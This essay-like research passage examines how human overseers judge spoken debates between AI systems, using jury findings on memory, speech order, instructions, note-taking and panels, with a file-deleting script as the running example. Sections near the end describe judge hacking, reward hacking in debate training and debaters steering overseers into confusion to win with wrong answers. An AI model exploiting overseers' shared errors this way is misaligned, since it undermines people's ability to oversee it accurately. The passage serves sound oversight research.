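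Animation may be better than a still picture for some arguments. Morell showed 126 students a six-minute video of an expert's testimony and asked them to write down what they remembered. Those who saw a computer animation recalled significantly more, and more accurately, while diagrams alone made no significant difference. An animation can show the order of events, which is what the two systems dispute in the debate about the script. But the students only had to remember the testimony, and someone can remember an animation clearly without noticing that it leaves something out.

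### Which aids should be neutral and which should be equal

The people running the debate should write any background lesson, just as they should explain the rule for deciding. A debater who wrote a tutorial on how file names work, for example, could leave out encoding or make it seem like the only thing that matters. A neutral author could do the same by accident. As a precaution, the organizers can have the systems write out their debate first, then prepare a short lesson on the technical terms either side uses, and let both systems object to it before the overseer hears anything.

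The debaters' voices should be as equal as possible. The debaters could supply only text, and separate software could read both sides at the same speed and volume. The overseer still needs to tell the debaters apart, so they need different voices. The company can swap these voices for half of its overseers. Flat delivery would remove some persuasive tricks but could make the arguments harder to follow. The software could instead use natural intonation for both sides, provided the debaters can't adjust it.

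Giving both systems slides is fairer than giving them to only one, but it may still favor a false argument if that argument is easier to draw. A single shared diagram would reduce this problem if both systems could correct it and the overseer could see any objections. If the systems disagreed about whether decoding comes before or after the check, the diagram could show both versions next to the relevant lines of code, so the overseer could see what she needs to find out before she lets the script run.

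## Whether several judges do better than one

A company could put the debate about the file-deleting script before several overseers instead of one. One may remember the remark about decoding when the others have forgotten it. If they talk, they may correct one another's mistakes, and if they vote, the majority may outvote someone who got it wrong. A group can get one of these benefits without the others. People who vote without talking can't remind one another of anything, and a long discussion may leave everyone with the same mistake, in which case a vote won't correct it.

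### Remembering more between them

In the first experiment by Lorek and colleagues, people recalled an average of 39% of the most important evidence from a half-hour trial. If three people each had an independent 39% chance of recalling a particular item, at least one of them would recall it 77% of the time, and in a jury of twelve someone almost certainly would. The real gain must be smaller, because people tend to remember the same striking things and forget the dull ones. Whoever remembers the item also has to mention it, but the others then only need to recognise it, and people recognise far more of a trial than they can recall unprompted.

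Ellsworth (1989), in *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, found that people who had deliberated about a murder trial did better on questions about its facts than people who had only watched it. In California, 216 adults watched a two-and-a-half-hour video of the trial without taking notes, then deliberated for an hour in 18 juries of twelve. Another 72 people watched but did not deliberate. The jurors averaged 8.8 correct answers on 14 multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 3.5.

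Recordings of the juries suggest how this happened. The defendant said the victim had come at him with a razor, but the coroner had found the razor folded in the victim's back pocket. Most juries mentioned this early, dropped it, and came back to it later. Somebody would suggest the dying man had folded the razor by reflex, or that a passer-by had put it in his pocket, and the others would eventually reject the idea as far-fetched. By the end of the hour, no jury still had an important fact wrong.

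Taking notes may add to this effect. Horowitz and Bordens found that it improved jurors' recall more in juries of twelve than in juries of six. The Scottish Government review suggests that in a larger jury, someone is more likely to have written down what the others missed.

Overseers who can search a transcript rely less on one another's memories, but they would still benefit from having several people who might think to search for "decode". Ellsworth warned that the trial she used concerned a simple killing, the kind familiar from television, and that juries might do worse with a longer case on an unfamiliar technical subject.

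### Correcting one another

Discussion did not help Ellsworth's jurors understand the law, although they spent about a fifth of their time on it. They averaged 11.7 correct answers on 18 true-or-false questions, which she reports was not significantly better than guessing. People who had not deliberated did just as well. When a jury changed its position on a point of law, it replaced a mistake with the correct rule 52% of the time and did the reverse 48% of the time. Two later mock jury studies, both of death penalty cases, also found poor understanding of the law after deliberation.

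A juror who remembers a fact can often convince the others because they recognise it once they hear it, but a juror trying to correct a rule that everyone else has misunderstood can't rely on that recognition. In the debate about the script, a panel would probably agree quickly on which system first mentioned backups. It might not agree on why decoding a name after checking it is dangerous, because that depends on understanding rather than memory.

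Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012), in *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations*, give a more encouraging picture. They recorded 50 real civil juries in Arizona, mostly in cases about car accidents and other injuries. Every juror had a written copy of the instructions, which averaged 17 pages. The researchers coded all 78,864 comments that the jurors made, of which 13,519 concerned the instructions. Slides published by the National Academies, an American scientific body, give the results, which appear here beside Ellsworth's:

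| | Ellsworth's mock juries | Real Arizona juries |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Written instructions | No | Yes |
| Accurate statements about the law | 51% | 79% |
| Wrong statements | 21% | 16% misunderstood the law and 3% resisted it |
| Unclear statements | 28% | 2% |

The Arizona jurors also corrected many of one another's mistakes. In one deliberation, a juror began to speculate whether a man had been paid for the hours he missed, and another interrupted to say that they couldn't consider that. Other jurors alone corrected 32% of the misunderstandings, and the trial judge alone corrected 9%. Including those that both jurors and the judge corrected, the total was about half, according to the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine.

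Factors other than the written instructions probably contributed to the difference between the two studies. The Arizona jurors decided real civil cases under different law and deliberated until they finished, while Ellsworth stopped her juries after an hour. The Arizona sample may also be unusual, because the lawyers and parties agreed to take part in only 22% of the eligible trials.

The researchers also classified statements differently. Ellsworth classified more than a quarter of them as unclear, and the Arizona team hardly any. Without the unclear statements, accuracy is about 71% in Ellsworth's juries and 80% in the Arizona ones, so the gap shrinks from 28 points to about ten.

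Even in Arizona, about half of the misunderstandings went uncorrected. The mistakes did not appear to affect most verdicts, but in several cases they influenced how much money the jury awarded. An overseer's rule is much shorter than 17 pages, so a panel should make fewer mistakes about it.

A panel should also take care in choosing who leads the discussion. Ellsworth's juries usually chose a man who said he had experience, and 16 of the 18 leaders were men, although 65% of the jurors were women. But the leaders were only slightly more likely than the other jurors to have served on a jury before (39% compared with 36%). An overseer who claims to know about computers could gain the same kind of influence over a debate about code.

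### Condorcet's calculation

A vote can improve accuracy even if nobody on the panel remembers or understands more than before. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed how this works when people's errors are independent, which means that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. If seven overseers are each right with probability *p*, the probability that at least four are right is

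P = Σₖ₌₄⁷ C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of seven. If each overseer is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time. A larger panel moves further from 50% in the same direction, so voting makes a group of people who are usually wrong even less accurate.

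The improvement also takes a lot of human time. Seven people listening to a 20-minute debate use two hours and 20 minutes in total to raise accuracy from 60% to 71%. Three people would reach 65%.

Independence matters at least as much as the number of people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes tests of this on panels of AI models. The researchers measured how strongly the models' errors went together, using a correlation ρ that is 0 for independent errors and 1 if all the models are right or wrong together. Their formula treats some questions as harder than others for everyone. The chance that a panel member gets a question right varies between questions, following a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are ps and (1 − p)s, where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ. The same formula gives these results for seven overseers:

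| Correlation between errors | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |

If overseers' errors have a correlation of only 0.2, adding six overseers improves accuracy by about four points, instead of the eleven expected if their errors were independent. On one of the tests, copies of the same AI model had correlations from 0.66 to 0.97. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine points, while predictions that accounted for the correlation were off by less than one. Models from different families also made correlated errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model 89.55%.

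People probably differ from one another more than copies of one model do. But overseers on a panel all hear the same debate, so a misleading argument can fool most of them at once.

### Debate before a jury

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the AI Security Institute, proposed having juries of people judge AI debates. He offered this as a partial remedy for judge hacking, in which debating systems exploit an overseer's regular mistakes. A jury helps if its members make different mistakes, but he warned that if they share a bias, combining their judgments can amplify the error.

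A panel can do worse than one person. Suppose half of all debates are straightforward, and each overseer is right in 90% of them. The other half contain a trick that most people fall for, and each overseer is right in 30% of them. A single overseer is then right in 60% of all debates. A panel of seven is right in almost all of the straightforward debates but only 13% of the ones with a trick, or 56% overall.

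Human overseers find some debates much harder than others. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the four stories. If each member of a seven-person panel had those chances of being right and voted independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time on the easiest story and 11% of the time on the hardest. Adding more people would make the panel more likely to be wrong about the hardest story.

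Carro and colleagues tested Voudouris's idea with both people and AI models. For the human votes, they took people who had read the same written debate separately and sorted them into 72 groups of three afterwards. The members never met or saw one another's answers. The researchers counted the votes in two ways, by simple majority and with each vote weighted by the person's confidence:

| Method | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
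|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both columns show votes by the same groups, so most of this improvement came from reading the debate. To see what voting adds, we need to compare the groups with individuals. The paper's figures imply that about 59% of all the people in the three experiments that supplied the groups' members were right after the debate. The groups did about four to seven points better, but with only 72 groups, that difference could easily be chance.

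The advantage of weighting by confidence is even less certain, because it produced only two more correct groups out of 72. In a group of three, weighting changes the result only when one person is more confident than the other two combined, such as one at 90 against two at 40. Weighting might help when confident people are more often right, as they were in these written debates. It would be risky if a pleasant or forceful voice could make listeners more confident but no more likely to be right.

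A shared false belief can make a group's verdict less accurate. In half of the groups in the same data, most members had started with a false belief about the general topic. After the debate, the majority vote was right in 41.7% of these groups, compared with 83.3% of the groups in which most members had started with the true belief. A company that doesn't know the answer can't sort its overseers by whether their starting beliefs are true, but it can choose people with different backgrounds and expectations.

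### When panel members talk before they vote

Discussion among real people did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. After reading a debate, 127 people joined small online groups and discussed it by typed message for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. But average confidence rose from 66 to 71, so a company should not take a panel's confidence after a discussion as a sign that the discussion made it more accurate.

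In another version, each of 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

These discussions were short and were usually about a scientific fact that nobody in the group could look up. Carro and colleagues cite better results from Navajas and colleagues, who found that one minute of discussion in small groups improved on people's independent judgments. Discussion may be most useful when people have noticed different things, which is more likely after a long spoken debate than after 600 words of text.

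Carro and colleagues also found that panel members with the right answer sometimes gave way to a wrong majority, but this result comes from panels of AI models. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, the researchers instructed each copy to start with either a true or a false general belief. Copies that were alone in having the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for copies that were alone in having the wrong answer.

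The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and gave them different personal backgrounds. Lone members with the right answer gave way 18.7% of the time, compared with 25.8% for those with the wrong answer. Because the models and the backgrounds changed together, we can't tell which mattered. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the reversal was statistically significant with seven members but not with three.

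Requiring the identical copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could explain most of the drop. This doesn't show how often people would give way, but it is a reason to record each overseer's answer privately before any discussion and to accept a divided panel at the end.

Ellsworth's juries provide some support for delaying an open vote. Nine began by voting and nine by discussing the case. Those that began with discussion talked more, spent more time on the important issues and brought out more facts. This may be because people who have just announced a position spend the discussion defending it. But the juries chose their own approach, so they may have differed in other ways.

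Each member of a panel could first write down an answer and a reason. The members could then discuss what they remember, check it against the transcript, and vote again in private. If any answers changed, the written reasons would help the company see whether people had learned of an argument they missed or had followed the majority.

### Panels that listen

If every member of a panel hears the same recording, order effects become a shared error. Suppose that each listener picks the honest side 70% of the time when it speaks last and 50% of the time when it speaks first, and that the listeners' errors are otherwise independent. For a panel of seven, the results would be:

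| Order of the speeches | Majority picks the honest side |
|---|---|
| Everyone hears the honest side last | 87% |
| Everyone hears the honest side first | 50% |
| Four hear it last and three hear it first | 74% |
| Three hear it last and four hear it first | 69% |

Varying the order raises average accuracy only slightly, from about 69% to 71%. Its larger benefit is making the panel's decision depend much less on who spoke last. The difference between the best and worst order falls from 37 points to about six.

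If the systems answer each other live, varying the order means running the debate twice and playing each version to part of the panel. This takes more computing time, but an honest debater that leaves its best argument out of one version might include it in the other, and no panel can make up for that omission itself. The two groups would then have heard different arguments, so members should read the transcript of the other version before they discuss the case.

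Members who listen to the same recording share its pronunciation errors as well as its order. If the synthetic voice slurs the word "after" in the sentence about decoding, everyone who hears it may miss the word. A company could use different voices for different members and have one or two members read the debate. Readers make mistakes too, but a badly pronounced word won't mislead them.

Members should also listen separately, so that each can pause or replay the recording without affecting the others. A lapse of attention is then likely to affect only one person, and the others can make up for it. A panel therefore protects better against forgetting than against a convincing argument that all its members misunderstand in the same way.

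## What the jury findings predict for spoken AI arguments

Most of the evidence on notes, instructions and routes to verdict comes from people who judged court cases. It applies to AI oversight only if spoken AI arguments make similar demands on a listener, overseers are enough like jurors, the effects are large enough to change decisions, and the experiments resemble the conditions in which overseers will work. Each of these assumptions holds better for some findings than for others.

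### Whether the tasks make the same demands

Jurors mostly decide what happened and whom to believe, while the overseer of the file-deleting script has to decide whether an argument's reasoning is sound. She can't consider whether a witness had a reason to lie about what he saw, and she may have no chain of human motives to turn into a story. The story model may therefore apply less to her than to a juror in a murder trial.

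This objection applies much less to the findings on memory. If an overseer hears early on that the script decodes names after checking them, she has to remember it when she decides, just as a juror has to remember where the police found the razor. The technical remark may be harder to remember because it is less vivid. The findings on instructions also carry over fairly well, since jurors and overseers both have to apply a rule that somebody else wrote.

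Forgetting one item may also be more harmful in a debate than in a trial. A juror who forgets one piece of evidence may still reach the right verdict from the rest. Under the rule about misleading claims, a single exchange can decide the debate, so an overseer who forgets that exchange may have no other basis for a decision.

### How far overseers resemble jurors

A company can choose overseers who do well in practice debates, train them for weeks, and tell them after each one whether they were right. Jurors usually serve once and never find out whether their verdict was correct. The highest scores in written AI debates came from people whom researchers had selected and trained, so results from ordinary jurors may underestimate how well overseers can do.

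Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. Liu and colleagues cite research in which even court judges let an irrelevant initial number influence them and made errors in statistical reasoning. Judges rarely learn whether they got the facts right, so this research isn't a fair test of training with feedback. An overseer can get reliable feedback only on questions with known answers, but the company needs her for questions without them. The more alike the two kinds of question are, the more her practice will help.

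Overseers also have a reason to defer that jurors lack, because they may well think an AI system is nearly always right, while a juror has no special reason to think that of either lawyer. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers, who had all completed a short version of the task beforehand, saw GPT-4's answers and could check them online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

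In the same researchers' preliminary experiment, an older model was right 75% of the time on its own, while people who could question it were right 69% of the time. Those people would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. Deferring to a model gives good scores while the model is usually right, but people who always defer can't catch its mistakes.

A debate between two copies of one model removes part of this problem, because the model's reputation supports both sides equally. This works only if the overseer doesn't know which answer the model gave before the debate.

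### Whether the effects are large enough to matter

Remembering more of a spoken argument might not change what overseers decide. Taking notes improved memory of the Bias murder trial but did not change the verdicts, and several of the experiments on written instructions found little or no benefit.

Some effects on decisions were large. People were roughly twice as likely to convict when the incriminating evidence came last instead of first, and note-takers who listened to the chemical company case were better at telling strong claims from weak ones.

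How often such an effect changes a decision depends on how evenly balanced the debates are. Suppose an overseer blocks a script when she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be dangerous, and the order of the speeches raises her estimate by ten points. This changes her decision only if her estimate would otherwise have been between 40% and 50%. That happens in one debate out of ten if her estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and in one out of four if they are spread evenly from 30% to 70%. The second case is more realistic, because a company would probably save debate for its hardest questions.

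The exact sizes of these effects are less reliable than their directions. Many of the jury experiments had only a few dozen people in each group, and in small experiments only large differences reach statistical significance, so the reported effects tend to be too large.

### Mock trials and ordinary working days

People in mock trials usually heard a case once, without pausing, and nothing depended on their verdict. An overseer can pause, replay and search, and her sessions can be much shorter than a trial. The company can also redesign the format. Courts may need a new law or an appeal ruling before they change how they instruct jurors, while a company could rewrite its rule and test it within a week. The jury findings therefore describe an overseer who doesn't use these advantages. Such overseers may still be common, since people often don't realise they have missed something.

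In other ways, overseers will be worse off than jurors. They will often have to judge subjects harder than a car accident or the topics in existing debate experiments. Carro and colleagues describe their own task as structurally simple, because its only difficulty was unfamiliar facts and it involved no long chains of reasoning. AI speakers also never have to search for a word, and they can talk as fast as the listener will tolerate.

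Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the pace, scale and opacity of AI systems make them very hard to supervise, and that social norms and institutions do not constrain these systems. A lawyer who lies to a court can lose her licence, but an AI debater faces only the penalties its developers build in.

Jurors and overseers may differ most in how many decisions they make. A juror decides one case, while an overseer who spends 40 minutes on each decision could make 12 in an eight-hour day. If one proposal in 200 is unsafe, she will see an unsafe one about every 17 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that it is hard to keep paying attention when nearly everything is fine.

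Suppose one in 200 proposals is unsafe, and an overseer blocks 90% of the unsafe ones and mistakenly blocks 5% of the safe ones. Only about one in 12 of her blocks will be correct. Her colleagues may start to treat her objections as a nuisance, and she may start to doubt them herself. Jury research can't predict how she will cope, because no juror does this job. A company could add practice debates with known flaws to her work, so that she encounters a real mistake every day and finds out whether she caught it.

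### Debaters trained on overseers' decisions

Lawyers are slow to learn what works on juries. If a phrase raised a lawyer's chance of winning from 48% to 52%, she would need about 4,900 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. At ten trials a year, that would take 490 years.

An AI debater can complete that many debates in training. Suppose it uses the phrase in 1% of its debates at first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of using it by 52/48, the ratio of the two success rates. It would use the phrase in half of its debates after about 57 rounds and in 99% after about 115. Nobody would have to intend this or even notice that the phrase worked. Real training is less regular, but it reinforces winning behavior in a similar way.

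Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this kind of judge hacking in an experiment without people. They trained an AI model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI model's verdicts as the reward. When the first model argued alone, its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. The judge also checked less and less, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

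Adding an opponent that criticised each answer largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the opponent, and then stayed high. But in early trials with no limit on length, the opponent soon won almost every debate by writing more. Limits of up to 150 words, or about a minute of speech, solved that problem but left less room to explain a subtle error.

These results may not apply to human overseers. The judge never learned from its mistakes, but a person can if told about them. Mathematics also has answers that a computer can check. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that much of what people want from AI is fuzzier. For example, they want code to be easy to maintain, not just to pass its tests.

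An opposing debater protects an overseer against some weaknesses better than others. If both debaters can sound confident equally well, both will learn to do it, and the advantage will roughly cancel out. But confusion mainly helps the side with the worse case. In *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Irving recalls that human debaters in early experiments discovered this and sometimes won with a wrong answer by steering the debate toward points where everything was confusing.

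This makes it harder to design a debate that allows for systematic human error, mistakes that most people make in the same direction. Designers could assume that people are wrong about a small share of questions, without knowing which, and accept an argument only if it would still hold after the overseer got a few answers wrong. But if overseers are wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask them, debaters that choose what to argue about could learn to draw most of their questions from that 1%.

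Existing experiments give little evidence of how bad this could get. Irving notes that they have run for only a couple of rounds, far fewer than the dozens in the original proposal. He also says the honest side kept winning in Khan and colleagues' debates even when the software stopped verifying quotations. That change should have helped a skilled and determined liar. Irving suggests that the debaters may have been bad at inventing plausible lies, inclined to tell the truth, or prone to giving themselves away. Whatever the reason, he thinks experiments have not yet tested the limits of the method.

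The change could also be sudden. Irving once wrote a program to play a board game and kept beating it as he increased how many moves ahead it searched. When he extended the search by another couple of moves, it beat him every time.

The jury findings predict where overseers are weak better than they predict how much a trained debater could gain from each weakness. A company could watch for debaters exploiting these weaknesses by including questions with known answers throughout training. If debaters became more convincing while overseers became less accurate on those questions, the company should stop training and find out why.

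### Predictions for each part of the format

The table gives the most likely effect on people who listen to AI arguments. "Strong" means several experiments agree, and "mixed" means good experiments disagree.

| Feature | Prediction for overseers who listen | Jury evidence | Main doubt about transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | They will recall few details unprompted but recognise many more | Strong | Overseers can replay the audio or search a transcript |
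| Order | The side that speaks last will gain an advantage, mostly in close debates | Moderate, with exceptions | AI debaters answer each other turn by turn, and the first speaker won more often in the written detective debates |
| Instructions | Plain wording and an example will help them apply the rule, and a written copy will help while they can see it | Moderate for wording, mixed for written copies | A one-sentence rule leaves less to misunderstand |
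| Notes | Notes will improve recall, especially in a notebook with headings that they keep until they decide | Strong in the laboratory, absent in real trials | Notes may add little to a searchable transcript |
| Routes to verdict | A route will help them apply the rule if they follow it, but its questions may favour one side | Mixed | Software can make overseers follow the route, which courts have not tested |
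| Slides | One side's slides will help memory and favour that side, while neutral visual aids will improve understanding | Moderate, from few experiments | The experiments on one-sided slides had no right answer |
| Panels | Discussion will restore forgotten facts but do less for misunderstood rules, and voting will help if errors are independent | Moderate | Debaters can learn to exploit errors that most people share |

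The prediction about recall is the most likely to hold, because it depends on ordinary limits of memory. The prediction about order is the least certain. The effect of order could reverse if the first speaker gets to explain what the dispute is about, so a company should measure it before choosing who speaks first.

### A 40-minute explanation in two formats

Suppose the company has fixed the file-deleting script, and its AI system now recommends running the script every night without anyone's approval. The system explains why in a 40-minute talk of about 6,000 words. At minute 6, it mentions that engineers tested the script on file names invented by the company's staff. At minute 31, it says no file name in the tests got past the check, so the script is also safe for files that customers upload. But customers may use names the staff never thought of.

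The overseer hears the talk once, with no notes, transcript or opponent. To notice the gap in the argument, she has to remember a remark made 25 minutes (about 3,750 words) earlier that sounded unimportant at the time. People who watched the half-hour murder trial recalled 39% of its most important evidence. If she has the same chance of remembering the remark, and a 60% chance of then seeing why it matters, she will notice the gap about 23% of the time. Otherwise she will probably approve the recommendation and feel well informed.

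The company could spend the same 40 minutes like this:

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Someone with no stake in the answer explains the technical terms and the rule for deciding, which stays on screen |
| 5–25 | Two AI systems debate five topics, with two minutes each per topic, while the overseer takes notes under a heading for each topic |
| 25–28 | She compares her notes with a one-page list of disputed points that both systems have approved |
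| 28–38 | She reads the disputed exchanges in the transcript and works through the five-question route, writing down her reasons |
| 38–40 | She rereads the rule and gives a single final judgment |

When the debate reaches testing, the first system says that no file name got past the check. Within two minutes, its opponent replies that the tests included only names staff had invented. The overseer writes this down. If she forgets it, she will see it on the list, so her chance of noticing the gap depends mainly on whether she understands the reply. That chance is 60% under the earlier assumption, and the opening lesson may raise it.

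At the second question of the route, she reads the exchange and sees that the first system replied only that the check treats every name the same way. That doesn't show that the check works on the names customers use, so she writes this down and refuses to let the script run unattended. The company can now test the script on names from real uploads, and would learn more from that than from another hour of debate.

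Asking for something checkable may be a good habit in general. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues found that readers who cited physical evidence to explain their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive. But nobody assigned readers to think about physical evidence, so the gap may only mean that better readers noticed it.

The new format has drawbacks. The first system now speaks for ten minutes instead of 40, so it may never mention who invented the file names. The company should therefore give the opponent the full explanation in writing before the debate. If the opponent still misses the gap, the list will leave it out too, and the overseer may trust the list more than she should. She also has to listen and write at the same time, which could make a difficult step harder to follow.

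Nobody has tested this combination. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that only experiments can settle such questions about human judgment, and this experiment would be simple. A company could hide a known flaw in half of its explanations, randomly assign people to the two formats, and count how often each group finds the flaws and how often it objects to explanations without flaws.

### When the overseer could just read

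The company should usually give her the text instead of speech. Even in the better format above, she settles the disputed point by reading. If she has a screen, enough time and no difficulty reading, the main reason to use audio is convenience.

Replacing the human overseer with a weaker AI system that reads the text would not be a safe alternative. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and most of the other models tested showed no reliable improvement.

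Some overseers need spoken arguments because they are blind or find long texts so difficult that they learn more by listening. A manager may also have to decide during a phone call or a meeting, where everyone hears the same briefing. In these cases, the debaters can keep their turns short and repeat the facts that each claim depends on. Someone else can search the transcript for the overseer and read the disputed exchange aloud.

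Urgent decisions are harder because they leave no time for a list or a route to verdict. A surgeon can't read a transcript while operating, and an engineer on a mast may have only a minute to respond to a warning. Jury research offers little help here, since juries take as long as they need. The people in charge can at least agree beforehand on what to do when two systems disagree, and choose an action that is easy to reverse. For example, if one system says an artery lies just below the surgeon's blade and the other says it doesn't, she can stop cutting and look.
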